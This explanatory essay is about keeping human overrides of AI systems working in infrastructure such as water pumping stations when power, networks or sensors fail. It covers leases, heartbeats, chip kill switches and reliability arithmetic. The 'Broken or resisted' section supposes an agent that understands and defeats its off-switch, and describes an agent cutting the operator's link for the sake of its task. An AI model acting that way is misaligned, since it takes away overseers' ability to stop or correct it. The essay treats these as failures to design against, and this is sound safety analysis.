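# Keeping human override of AI working when power, networks or sensors fail

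## What a human override depends on

A human override is any act by which a person stops an automated system or replaces its decision with their own. A worker who hits the red button on a machine tool is overriding it, as is a pilot who takes the controls back from the autopilot. As companies hand pumps, vehicles and computer networks over to AI, they and their regulators count on overrides as the last protection when the software goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines, that the Act leaves open what counts as a safe state. Besides the button, a working override needs sensors, screens, staff, radio masts, relays and batteries, and a storm or a blackout can disable several of these just when somebody needs to intervene.

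### A pumping station at night

In this invented example, a water company has a pumping station at the foot of a hill. Three electric pumps lift treated water into a covered reservoir at the top, which supplies a town of 30,000 by gravity. A full reservoir lasts the town about eight hours. An AI agent (software built on a language model that acts through tools instead of only producing text) runs on a computer at the station. Every few minutes it reads the reservoir level, pipe pressure, forecast demand and electricity price, and switches pumps on or off. Nobody works at the station at night. One operator supervises it and a dozen other sites from a control room 40 km away, over the public mobile network.

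Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in simulation. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, language-model agents controlled seven pumps at two stations in a computer model of a sewer network in eastern China. Over ten real storms, flooding and overflow were 69 to 91 percent lower than under the fixed rule the stations use today, which starts a pump when the water in a tank reaches a set level. If the agents' proposed action fails a set of checks, the software falls back on that rule. The results give utilities a reason to want such a system, but because the sewer was simulated, they are little evidence of how reliable it would be in the field.

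Suppose that at 02:10 the reservoir is nearly full and the pumps are still running because the agent has overestimated the morning's demand. In twenty minutes the reservoir will overflow down the hillside. The operator has to stop the pumps, and her command depends on five steps, which make up the override path.

To notice a problem, she needs a level sensor that reads correctly, a link that carries the reading, a screen that shows it, and some attention left over from the other dozen sites. If the agent writes the summary she reads, she is relying on it to report its own mistakes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an accident-analysis method to AI, lists among the causes of lost control a human controller who depends on the AI for monitoring and so never corrects its errors. Software can also act faster than people can check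 it, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, calls the "speed-oversight gap". Twenty minutes is a comfortable margin for a reservoir, but she would have no time to stop software from shutting a valve in a second.

To decide to stop the station, she needs to know what it should be doing, and she needs time and the authority to act without waking a manager. People fail at this step even with a working switch in reach. Perez recounts how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and lay caught in the steps, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later.

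To override the AI, the operator has to send a command to the station. This requires a working computer in the control room, a login that the server accepts, a modem at the station, and a mobile mast within range of it. All of this equipment needs power.

The station then has to carry out the command. A controller there opens the contactors (the heavy electrical switches that feed the motors) and closes a motor-driven valve to stop the water in the pipe from running back down the hill. The command must also take priority over the agent's, or the agent will start the pumps again at its next cycle.

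The station also has to reach a *safe state*, a condition it can be left in without causing harm. The motors wind down, the valve closes, the level stops rising, and a reading sent to the control room confirms it. This state is safe only for a limited time, because the reservoir will be empty a little after ten in the morning unless somebody has restarted the pumps.

### Four ways the surroundings degrade

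When the station loses mains power, the pumps stop without the operator having to shut them down. But the valve's motor also loses power, the sensor and modem have to run on whatever batteries they have, and the nearest mobile mast may fail because it uses the same local grid. The operator can no longer check whether the station is safe or send a command to make it safe.

The waterworks in Richmond, Virginia, which used conventional automation rather than AI, had an outage of this sort on January 6, 2025. SEH's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025), an engineering firm's investigation for the state's drinking-water regulator, reconstructs the sequence. A winter storm cut the plant's power supply at about 5:45 a.m., and the automatic switch to the second supply failed. The pumps that moved water onward stopped, but gravity kept carrying water through the filters into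 an underground tank, and from there into the pump and electrical rooms. The batteries meant to close the filter valves failed, and they had never been on the maintenance schedule. Within ten minutes the basement held at least six feet of water, according to Axios' *2 power outages, massive early flooding and more takeaways* (2025).

Every step of the path was broken that morning, though the outage did not cause every failure. Alarms from the electrical switchgear had stopped reaching the control room before the outage, and the monitoring screens showed wrong data until midnight. The night shift had no qualified electrician to decide what to do about the failed switch. The plant lost its network connections. The valves would not close on battery power, and the flood put their hand controls out of reach. Most importantly, losing power did not leave the plant in a safe state, because gravity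 kept the water flowing. The outage lasted an hour and twenty minutes, but residents had to boil their water until January 11.

If the mobile link to the pumping station fails while the power stays on, the pumps keep running, because the agent runs on a computer at the site and does not need the control room. The operator can no longer see the level or send a stop command, and the pumps can be stopped only from the panel on site. A slow or patchy link is harder to judge than a dead one, because the screen may show a level that is ten minutes old and a stop command may arrive after the reason for it has passed. If the company rents its AI from a distant data center, the same fault also cuts off the agent, and the pumps follow whatever default the installer set. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity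 agency wrote with partner agencies abroad, warns that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need the internet to work, and tells buyers to ask vendors whether theirs can work without it.

Partial sensor failure is the least visible of the four. Suppose the reservoir's level sensor reads one meter low. The power is on, the link is good, the operator is awake and the stop command would work at once, but her screen shows room to spare, so she has no reason to use it. The agent relies on the same sensor, so it keeps pumping. A fallback to a simple level-based rule, of the kind Tian and colleagues use, would not help if it relied on that sensor too.

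The operators of Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri, pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir at night, controlling the pumps over a microwave link from a distant control room. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) gives the readings for December 14, 2005. One pump had already shut down automatically. At 5:15 a.m., with the display at 1,593.7 feet, the operator sent the command to stop the other, following instructions to do so just before the automatic cut-off. The pump stopped, but the display read about four feet too low. The true level was about 1,597.7 feet, and water was already pouring over the lowest point of the reservoir wall, at 1,597.0 feet. The embankment gave way at about the same time, and the reservoir emptied in some 25 minutes.

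In October, staff had seen that the piping around the pressure sensors had shifted and that the readings were low, so they lowered the automatic cut-off by two feet to compensate. By December the error had grown to about four feet. On the morning before the breach, a separate gauge in the power plant read 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir's own sensors. Two backup probes near the rim should have stopped the pumps whatever the main sensors showed. But the backup triggered only after both probes had been wet for a full minute, and the upper one sat 0.7 feet above the lowest point of the wall, so water could spill over before the backup triggered.

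The fourth kind of degradation is a failure that nobody at hand has met before. Suppose the agent begins switching pumps on and off every forty seconds, while every individual reading stays within its limits. No alarm covers the pattern, and the manual doesn't describe it. The operator may well notice late, and when she does, she cannot tell whether a sudden stop would end the trouble or send a pressure surge down the pipe. The equipment is intact, but she lacks the knowledge she needs for the "notice" and "decide" steps, so she cannot be confident that the usual stopped state is the safe one.

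Written procedures help only as far as the people who wrote them foresaw the event. SEH's *Root Cause Analysis* (2025) found that staff at the Richmond plant followed the flood checklist exactly, but the portable pumps it called for could move only about 1,700 gallons a minute, against an inflow of roughly 42,000. The flow chart for power cuts assumed a generator as the backup and did not cover switching between two utility supplies, which was the actual problem. Maintenance records describe milder floods in 2021 and 2022, so an event should count as unfamiliar if the people on shift don't know it and their procedures don't cover it, even if it is on record. AI will create more such events. CISA considers it inevitable that putting AI into industrial plants creates new failure states, and asks operators to include in their procedures how to bypass or replace the AI. This is sound advice,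 but it covers only the failures somebody has thought of.

The storm that cuts power to both the pumping station and the mobile mast causes a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several parts that people expected to fail separately. The company had planned on two protections, since a power cut would stop the pumps and a working link would let the operator check on them. These were not independent, because the station and the mast shared a grid and one outage could both stop the pumps and cut the link. Taum Sauk also had a common-cause failure. Its operators averaged the signals of several sensors, which reduces independent errors, but the sensors were all in the same piping, which had shifted, so averaging could not remove the error they shared.

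### When stopping is safe

A conveyor belt that loses power can safely stay stopped indefinitely. An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state, and neither does a ventilator, the machine that breathes for a patient. A chemical reactor holds material hot and under pressure, and Perez explains that an abrupt halt can cause the release the operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut the plant down in a set order. AI systems fall all along this range. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, an agenda for AI safety research, point out that switching off a system that is driving a car means handing the driving to something else. The pumping station lies between the extremes, because it can stay stopped safely only as long as the reservoir lasts.

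Engineers plan for the loss of a part in two broad ways. A *fail-safe* design uses the loss itself to reach the safe state. An electromagnet holds the station's contactors closed against a spring, so when the current fails, the spring opens them and the motors stop. Richmond's filter valves, by contrast, needed power to close. A *fail-operational* design, which a ventilator needs, keeps working after a part has failed, perhaps at reduced capacity. At the pumping station, this might mean a generator and a simple controller that takes over from a crashed agent and runs one pump according to the reservoir level. CISA recommends a fallback of this sort, to ordinary automation or manual operation, for every industrial process that uses AI.

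*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines fail-safe and fail-operational by how a system behaves under a stated set of faults, so neither label need hold for the system as a whole. (The paper uses a separate term, fail-degraded, for systems that keep running with reduced function; here, fail-operational covers both full and reduced operation.) By these definitions, the pumping station's motors are fail-safe against a power cut, but no part of the station is fail-safe against a sensor that reads a meter too low.

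### Stopping, taking over and answering

Overrides also differ in how much of the path they use, and for how long. The operator can stop the pumps if one short message gets through. To take over from the agent and run the pumps herself, she needs fresh readings, a two-way link that works for hours, and the skill to run the station by hand. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose that skill, and they would need it most when the AI or the plant has failed. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on robots in critical infrastructure, recommends lighter supervision for everyday inspection of power lines and wind farms, and puts a human in command during large-scale outages. This arrangement relies most on the override path when the path is likely to be in its worst condition.

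*AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes an agent for Jordan's water network that can set pump speeds, close valves and isolate zones, but must wait for an operator's approval before any critical action. If the link to the operator fails, an agent like this has to wait, whereas the one at the pumping station keeps pumping because it needs no permission. In the same way, self-driving taxis stalled in traffic in December 2025 while they waited for help from remote staff. Waiting is harmless when the decision is whether to flush a pipe, but when it is whether to close a valve on a burst main, the water keeps running until somebody replies. A designer can let the agent proceed after a time limit, but it would then act without approval whenever a broken link kept the operator from replying.

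### Broken or resisted

All of these overrides fail because something in the path is broken, but an override can also fail because the AI works against it. Perez writes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a capable enough agent can understand the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Song and colleagues make a similar distinction. They class off-switches and override protocols as conventional tools, and deal separately with systems that may actively undermine control. The two failures can look identical from the control room, where the operator sends the stop command and the pumps keep running. A larger battery or a second radio link will fix a broken path but do nothing about an AI that has an incentive to disable its off switch.

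The subject here is the broken override, though the line between that and an override the agent disables on purpose is not always clear. If the mains fail, the agent, which also manages the station's batteries, might switch off the modem to save charge for the level sensor. This would cut the operator off, even though the step made sense for the agent's task and the agent had no aim concerning her. That counts as a broken override, and the company could prevent it by wiring the modem to a battery outside the agent's control.

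## Formal results: stopping a machine over an unreliable link

When the mobile link to a pumping station is patchy, an operator can press "stop" and not know whether the command arrived. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that if a link can lose any message, no exchange over it, however long, can make both ends certain that they have agreed to act together. Engineers get around this by building machines that stop unless they keep receiving permission to run, but these machines sometimes stop needlessly when the permission signal is lost.

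### The two generals

Halpern and Moses (1990) tell the standard version of the story in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley, with the enemy between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and the generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture on any trip. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

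General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so he can't attack yet. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that A received the acknowledgement, and he knows A won't attack without it, so B can't attack either. A then has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, but he doesn't know whether B received that, and so on. The generals never attack, even though every message arrives.

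No cleverer scheme would help, as a short proof shows. Suppose some scheme leads to a safe attack once the messenger has delivered five messages. Whoever sent the fifth attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if the enemy had captured the messenger carrying it. The scheme guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, so the other general must then attack too, without the fifth message. Four messages were therefore enough. The same reasoning reduces four to three, and eventually to none. But with no messages B has never heard of the plan, so no such scheme can exist.

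As *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains, each delivered message adds one layer of knowledge: B knows the plan, then A knows that B knows it, then B knows that A knows that. A guaranteed joint attack requires all of the infinitely many layers at once, a condition called common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* shows that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks. The theorem assumes that the generals do not attack if no message gets through, but that assumption need not hold for a stop mechanism.

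### What follows for a stop button

The operator cannot rely on a "send stop" button alone, because a dead link can't deliver the command. If she presses it and receives no confirmation, she can't tell whether the link lost her command and the pumps are still running, or it lost the station's reply and they have stopped. Adding more acknowledgements would only shift the uncertainty to a different message.

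She can still learn that the pumps have stopped. She needs only one confirmation from the station, and she doesn't have to acknowledge it. The generals need certainty that both will attack because attacking alone is disastrous, whereas the station can safely stop the pumps on its own, at least until the reservoir runs low. She can also press the button again, since a second stop command has no effect on stopped pumps. If each message independently had a one in ten chance of being lost, five in a row would be lost once in 100,000 attempts. In practice, losses come in clusters, and a mobile mast without power will lose all five. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* similarly notes that the probability of losing a message is often hard to determine in the situations the generals' story represents.

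Taking over a machine is harder than stopping it. If the operator wants to run the pumps herself, the agent should give up control only if she has taken it, and she should take it only if the agent has given it up, or their commands will clash. Each side's action is safe only if the other acts too, so the generals' problem applies in full. A designer can avoid the problem by allowing a gap in which neither is in control and the pumps are stopped.

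*What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026) disputes the scope of the impossibility result. It argues that the endless acknowledgements arise only because the theorem treats each message as a separate one-way act. If two machines communicate through transactions that either complete at both ends or leave both unchanged, a completed transaction gives them common knowledge at once. The conclusion follows if such transactions exist. But Halpern and Moses show that, even when no messages are lost, common knowledge requires actions that are simultaneous at both ends, which practical distributed systems can't guarantee. A mobile network can't guarantee them in a storm, so the impossibility result still applies to the pumping station.

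### Permission that expires

The pumps can be set to stop unless they receive a message to keep running. This is the opposite of what the theorem assumes about the generals, and it removes the difficulty because the operator doesn't have to send the station anything at the critical moment. The rule has been in the station's controller since installation.

The simplest version is a *heartbeat*, a short message that the control room sends at regular intervals. If the station receives none for 60 seconds, a timer opens the contactors. The station can't detect whether the link failed, the control room's computer failed or the operator chose to stop the pumps, but it stops in every case. A plain heartbeat can fail if the network queues messages and delivers them late, because a heartbeat sent five minutes earlier can restart the timer and keep the pumps running on outdated permission.

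A *lease* fixes this by putting an end date on the permission. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for shared computer files and defined a lease as a contract giving its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". In their system, a workstation keeps a local copy of a file and holds a lease on it for, say, ten seconds. During that time, the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or the network has split, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change without needing a reply from the workstation.

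The pumping station's operator would be in the server's position. Her control room would send the station leases such as "the agent may run the pumps until 02:11:00", each replacing the last. To stop the pumps, she would send a stop command, which works at once if the link is good, and stop renewing the lease. If the command never arrives, the pumps still stop when the lease expires, and she can work out the latest time this will happen.

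### The bound, and its price

Call the length of the lease L, and suppose the control room issues the last one at time zero by its own clock. That lease expires at time L, and any earlier one expires sooner. The station's clock may run behind the control room's by at most ε, so the station acts on the expiry no later than L + ε. The motors and the valve then take at most R to come to rest. The station therefore halts within

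L + ε + R.

With a 60-second lease, clocks that agree to within a second, and 20 seconds for the motors to wind down and the valve to close, this gives 60 + 1 + 20 = 81 seconds. The figure holds even if the link fails the moment the operator decides to stop. Message delay doesn't change it, because a lease that arrives late still expires at the same time. If leases instead gave a duration that the station counted from arrival, any delay would add to the total.

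A clock error at the leaseholder is dangerous only if the clock runs slow. Gray and Cheriton point out that the leaseholder may then keep using a lease after it has expired, whereas a fast clock only makes it give up the lease early. A slow clock at the station would therefore let the pumps overrun, while a fast one would cause needless stops.

The 81-second figure also holds only if the timer and contactors work, the valve has power to close, and the agent cannot change the clock or issue its own leases. The renewals must also stop. If a server in the control room renews leases automatically, it will keep doing so while the operator is asleep or locked out of the server. The count starts only when she stops renewing, so the time she takes to notice the problem and decide must be added to the 81 seconds.

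A shorter lease would stop the pumps sooner, but it would also stop them whenever the link dropped out briefly for no important reason. Suppose the link drops out 439 times in a month. On 400 occasions it returns within ten seconds, on 36 it takes between ten seconds and a minute, and on three it takes longer than a minute, including one outage of more than ten minutes. If the control room renews the lease every second, a dropout stops the pumps roughly when it outlasts the lease. These figures are invented, but they show the trade:

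| Lease length | Latest halt after the last renewal | Needless stops in the month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 31 seconds | 39 |
| 60 seconds | 81 seconds | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 621 seconds | 1 |

Shortening the lease from 60 seconds to 10 cuts the maximum stopping delay by 50 seconds but causes 36 extra stops. Each restart wears the motors and sends a pressure change down the pipe. A crew that has to deal with more than one false stop a day may well bypass the timer, which would remove the limit on the stopping delay.

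It makes more sense to work out the lease length from the hazard. The reservoir overflows twenty minutes (1,200 seconds) after the trouble begins. If the operator needs eight minutes to notice and decide, 720 seconds remain. Subtracting 21 seconds for the clocks and the run-down gives a maximum lease of 699 seconds, so the ten-minute lease would do. For a valve that software can slam shut in one second, no practical lease is short enough, and the protection has to be a limit on the valve itself.

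Gray and Cheriton faced a much easier trade-off in their file system, because an expired file lease causes only a short delay while the workstation asks again, whereas an expired lease on a pump can leave a town without water. Ten-second leases cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what asking the server every time required, and kept the total load within 5 percent of what permanent leases would have needed.

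### The default when contact is lost

Any machine that works at a distance needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact, and drones and spacecraft have one as standard. The machine can stop, carry on, or carry on for a limited time. Early file systems had the same choices. Gray and Cheriton describe a prototype of the Andrew file system that overloaded its server by checking with it every time a workstation used a file. The later version let workstations use their own copies until the server notified them that the copies were out of date, so a workstation that had lost contact could go on using an outdated file. Its designers limited the damage by having workstations check in every ten minutes.

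To see what each rule assumes, suppose a warehouse in the town catches fire at three in the morning. The fire burns through the cable that serves the mobile mast, and the station loses contact. The reservoir is a quarter full, which is enough for two hours at the usual rate. The fire hydrants triple the draw, so without pumping the reservoir will be empty in forty minutes.

The case for stopping depends on two assumptions, that the stopped state will stay safe until contact returns and that an unsupervised machine is more dangerous than a stopped one. Both hold for a conveyor belt, but neither holds in the fire, because the water will run out long before anyone repairs the cable, and dry hydrants are more dangerous than an unsupervised pump.

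People who would let the agent carry on assume that silence is usually unrelated to the machine's condition, that an interruption does more harm than an uncorrected error, and that somebody can still reach the site if the error is serious. The second premise clearly holds in the fire. The first is weaker, because the event that cut the link may also have damaged the plant. If the burning warehouse collapses and breaks a water main, the agent will detect a falling level and respond by pumping more water into the broken main. The third premise fails if the fire closes the road to the station.

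A time limit is a sensible compromise for ordinary dropouts. It works only if the designer can tell beforehand how long the machine can safely run unsupervised, contact usually returns within that time, and stopping is acceptable if it doesn't. With a one-hour limit, the pumps would keep the hydrants supplied until four o'clock and then shut down with the fire still burning, so the limit would only postpone the choice between stopping and carrying on.

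An attacker who can jam the link can cut off the town's water if the pumps stop when the link goes silent, or prevent the operator from stopping a faulty agent if the pumps keep running. No rule protects against both attacks, so the company has to decide which it fears more.

Much of the dispute goes away if the lease covers the agent and not the pumps. When the lease expires, the agent loses its authority over the contactors, and the simple level-based controller takes over. The town still has water, and software that nobody can supervise is no longer in charge. This requires a working level sensor and a fallback controller that can meet emergency demand, since one allowed to run only one of the three pumps would not keep up with the hydrants. The arrangement also wouldn't save water from a broken main. But it handles the fire better than any of the three rules applied to the whole station,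 and it makes a short lease much less disruptive, because expiry no longer stops the water.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Some researchers want to put software agents on leases of this kind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep memory and permissions over long periods, describes a protocol in which a parent agent gives authority to a descendant only for as long as the parent keeps sending heartbeats. If the parent shuts down, the descendant's authority expires within a provable time limit. A parent that malfunctions but keeps running would still send heartbeats, so the descendant would keep its authority.

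Other proposals put the lease in the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that data-center AI chips contain a security module that blocks them from operating without an up-to-date licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The main purpose was to enforce export controls, since smuggled chips would stop working. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) justifies its design with the same reasoning as for the pumps: an "off" signal cannot reliably reach shielded chips in unknown places, so the chips must stop by themselves. Thousands of small security blocks would be scattered across each chip, and each block would shut down a piece of essential circuitry when its allowance ran out. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a percent of the chip's area.

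How quickly such a chip stops depends on what the licence measures. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) sketched a simpler version for existing chips that needs only a firmware update. Each licence grants a number of clock cycles instead of a period of time. His example licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A chip that counts cycles doesn't need a trustworthy calendar clock, but its licences lack the absolute expiry time on which the bound depends. An owner who has saved ten licences can run the chip for nearly ten weeks after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more.

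Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, has suggested a much shorter lease, in which each data-center chip would wait for a message from the authorities every minute and stop operating if none came (Hall, 2026, *What even is an AI kill switch?*). The chips would halt little more than a minute after the authorities stopped sending messages, but they would also halt if an outage blocked the messages for longer than that. Even a service that works 99.99 percent of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year, and if those minutes came together, every chip that relied on it would stop.

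An attacker could cause the same outage on purpose. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement the chipmaker published in 2025, objects that kill switches "create single points of failure", and lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that uses its chips. NVIDIA has an obvious commercial interest here, and part of the list is beside the point, because CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-center chips. Still, the objection to a single authority is sound, and hospitals and utilities that rent AI from data centers would lose it along with everyone else. (NVIDIA has since built a stop of its own. Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, describes a product called Sentry, which can quarantine a misbehaving agent within milliseconds.)

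Petrie answers with licences that last for days, backup copies of the signing keys in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and satellite links or hand-carried storage devices for when the network is down. Longer licences give people time to repair an outage, but they can't stop an AI that has to be off within the hour. Several regulators could also share the power to sign. If any two out of three were enough, chips would still get licences with one regulator offline, and a thief would need two keys. Requiring all three would make theft harder, but one failure could halt every chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that many states will reject a remote off-switch that gives one party leverage over them, and says nobody has yet designed a shared version in detail.

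In the 2025 design, each block's allowance also returns to zero when the chip loses power, so a licence with days left on it is worthless after a blackout. If a storm takes down both the power and the network, the chips can't restart when the power comes back until someone brings in new licences. Backup generators make this less likely. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centers kept running after losing their grid connection, and for that reason calls cutting grid power a weak way to stop an AI. The firmware design would recover better because its chips can keep spare licences in memory, but those spares also delay a deliberate stop.

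As with the pumps, a missed renewal can have milder consequences than a full stop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for chips that run at reduced capacity once a licence expires, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) prefers restrictions to immediate shutdown after a missed check-in. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing chips gradually, because a complete shutdown also disrupts harmless work on the same system. Slowing a chip can keep a hospital's software usable during an outage at the licensing authority, but it can also let a dangerous AI keep running at a lower speed. A chip that has only lost contact cannot distinguish between these cases.

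Chip licences are also far from ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives controls built into chips its lowest readiness grade, meaning that no working prototype exists, and gives data-center-level controls its highest. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that where a data center's owner cooperates, the local off-switch is simple because "you literally unplug a cable."

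## Reliability figures: how often a stop works when it is needed

A lease stops the pumps on time only if the timer and the contactors work. For decades, nuclear engineers have tracked how often this kind of equipment fails, and some of their figures are very good. But most of these figures describe normal operation, and operators are more likely to need an override when something has gone wrong.

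### An ordinary day and a blackout

Suppose the override path at the pumping station has five parts: the display in the control room, the operator, the mobile network, the station's backup battery, and the controller with its switches and valve. On an ordinary day each part works 99 percent of the time, and their failures are unrelated. An override needs all five, so it works with probability

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.95.

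About one attempt in twenty fails, although each part fails only once in a hundred.

Then a blackout hits the district. It stops the motors, but the operator still has to close the valve from the control room, or the water in the pipe will run back down the hill. Many masts have lost power, so the network works only 60 percent of the time. The display is up to date 90 percent of the time, and the station's battery, which now has to run the modem and the valve, holds out 80 percent of the time. The operator and the controller are as reliable as before. The override now works with probability

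0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.42.

The percentages for the parts are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones. The 42 percent is the conditional probability that the override works during a blackout. If blackouts take up one day in a thousand, they barely change the long-run average, and a company that tests the path at random times will still measure 95 percent. The company should care more about how often the override works when somebody needs it. If half of those occasions fall in blackouts, it works only 69 percent of the time.

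Even the 42 percent figure assumes that the parts fail independently once the blackout has begun, but a long blackout drains the batteries at the masts and at the station together. With the same five percentages, the chance that everything works could range from 28 percent, if no two parts ever fail on the same occasion, to 60 percent, if the other parts fail only when the network does.

The company might respond by building a complete second path, with another operator and display in another control room, and another battery, controller and valve at the station. If the two paths fail independently, both are down on only 0.24 percent of ordinary days, so the override works 99.8 percent of the time. In a blackout, two truly independent paths would manage 67 percent. But if both use the same mobile network, the figure rises only from 42 to about 55 percent:

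0.60 × [1 − (1 − 0.706)²] = 0.55,

where 0.706 is the chance that the other four parts of one path work. Further duplicates could never raise it above 60 percent, because all of them need the network. On an ordinary day, sharing the network costs a single percentage point (98.8 percent instead of 99.8), so routine tests would give the company little reason to suspect the weakness.

### Faults that stay hidden until a test

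Much of an override path sits idle for months, and an idle part can break without anybody noticing. Engineers rate such a part by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work at the moment somebody calls on it. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ a year, and staff test the part every T years and repair whatever they find. The chance that the part is broken is close to zero just after a test and climbs steadily to about λT just before the next one. On average, then,

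probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2.

The formula holds when λT is small and the test finds every fault. A contactor that develops a hidden fault once in fifty years (λ = 0.02) and is tested yearly fails on about 1 percent of demands. Monthly tests would cut this to 0.08 percent. After ten years without a test, it would have an 18 percent chance of being broken. The valve batteries at the Richmond waterworks had never been on the maintenance schedule, so they faced the same growing risk of a hidden fault.

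A second contactor in series helps, since either one can cut the power. How much it helps depends on β, the fraction of faults that are common-cause failures, for example from a bad batch of springs or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. The chance that both fail is roughly

[(1 − β)λT]² / 3 + βλT / 2.

The first term covers separate faults present in both devices at the same time. Its divisor is 3 and not 4 because staff test both devices on the same day, so both are most likely to be broken toward the end of the interval. The second term is the single-device formula applied to shared faults. With yearly tests and β at 10 percent, the terms are 0.01 percent and 0.10 percent, for a total of about 0.11 percent. With the second contactor, the stop fails one-ninth as often, and shared faults cause nine-tenths of the remaining failures.

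A third contactor of the same type would barely help, bringing the total down to 0.10 percent. Testing twice as often would halve the total. Replacing one contactor with a different make would bring it down to 0.03 percent if that reduced the shared fraction to 2 percent.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this kind of calculation in reverse for the circuit breakers that shut down reactors. Its staff used the breakers' recorded failure rates to work out how often plants would have to test them for the whole shutdown system to meet a target of 3 failures in 100,000 demands.

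### Reactor trips

A *trip* stops a reactor quickly by dropping neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. In Westinghouse reactors, the electricity that holds the rods up passes through two breakers in series, so opening either one lets the rods fall. Sensors feed two separate sets of logic circuits, each of which opens its own breaker. An operator can also trip the reactor with a switch in the control room.

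In *Reliability Study*, Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) counted 1,845 unplanned trips at US Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995. The shutdown system as a whole never failed. From that record alone, they estimated 1 failure in about 3,700 demands, though a rate as high as 1 in 1,000 was still plausible. For a more precise estimate, they used about 15,000 reports on individual parts to work out failure rates, then combined these in a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of broken parts that would disable the system. The result was 2.2 failures in 100,000 demands, or 1 in about 45,000.

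Shared causes account for roughly 95 percent of that figure. If parts only failed separately, the system would fail about once in a million demands, so common-cause failures make it some twenty times worse. The largest single item, at 46 percent, is the loss of both circuit cards that pass the trip signal to the breakers. One plant lost both cards in 1989, but Eide and colleagues left the event out of their main calculation because maintenance work had broken the cards during a shutdown and staff found out before restarting. With no actual double failure to count, they based the estimate on failures of single cards and on how often failures were shared among the system's other parts. The result implies a shared fraction of about 3 percent. Leaving the event out was defensible, but it makes the most important number in the model one of the least directly observed.

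Tests did not catch every broken card either. In another recorded case, in 1991, maintenance broke a card and the plant started up without anyone noticing. Staff discovered the fault only when they reviewed an unplanned trip, which the other set of circuits had carried out.

The main estimate gives the operator no credit. Eide and colleagues also calculated how much a manual trip would help, assuming that an operator fails to act 1 percent of the time when the trip signals are showing and 50 percent of the time when most of them are missing. In failures per million demands, the results were:

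| What fails | Automatic trip only | With manual trip as backup |
|---|---|---|
| Logic circuits | 13 | 0.13 |
| Sensor channels | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Trip breakers | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Control rods | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The manual switch bypasses the logic circuits, so it removes nearly all the risk from their failure. It only halves the risk from failed sensor channels, because the operator often has no signal to act on. It doesn't reduce the risk from stuck breakers or rods, since it depends on the same ones. Overall, the switch cuts failures by about three-quarters.

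In reactors built by General Electric, the manual trip shares more of its path with the automatic one. The NRC's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* puts the failure rate for 1984 to 1995 at 5.8 in a million demands, essentially all of it from shared causes. A manual trip reduces this by only about 55 percent, because its signal passes through the same relays and depends on the same valves. In 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at the Browns Ferry plant failed to insert fully. The summary links this to drainage problems in the tank-like volume that receives water during a trip, which many rods share.

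These figures are impressive for machines but a poor guide to an override that begins with a person. Eide and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, a 1 percent failure rate for the operator, which is about 450 times the rate they calculated for the automatic system. Unless the pumping station has an automatic stop, its override cannot be more reliable than its operator.

### Two failures at Salem

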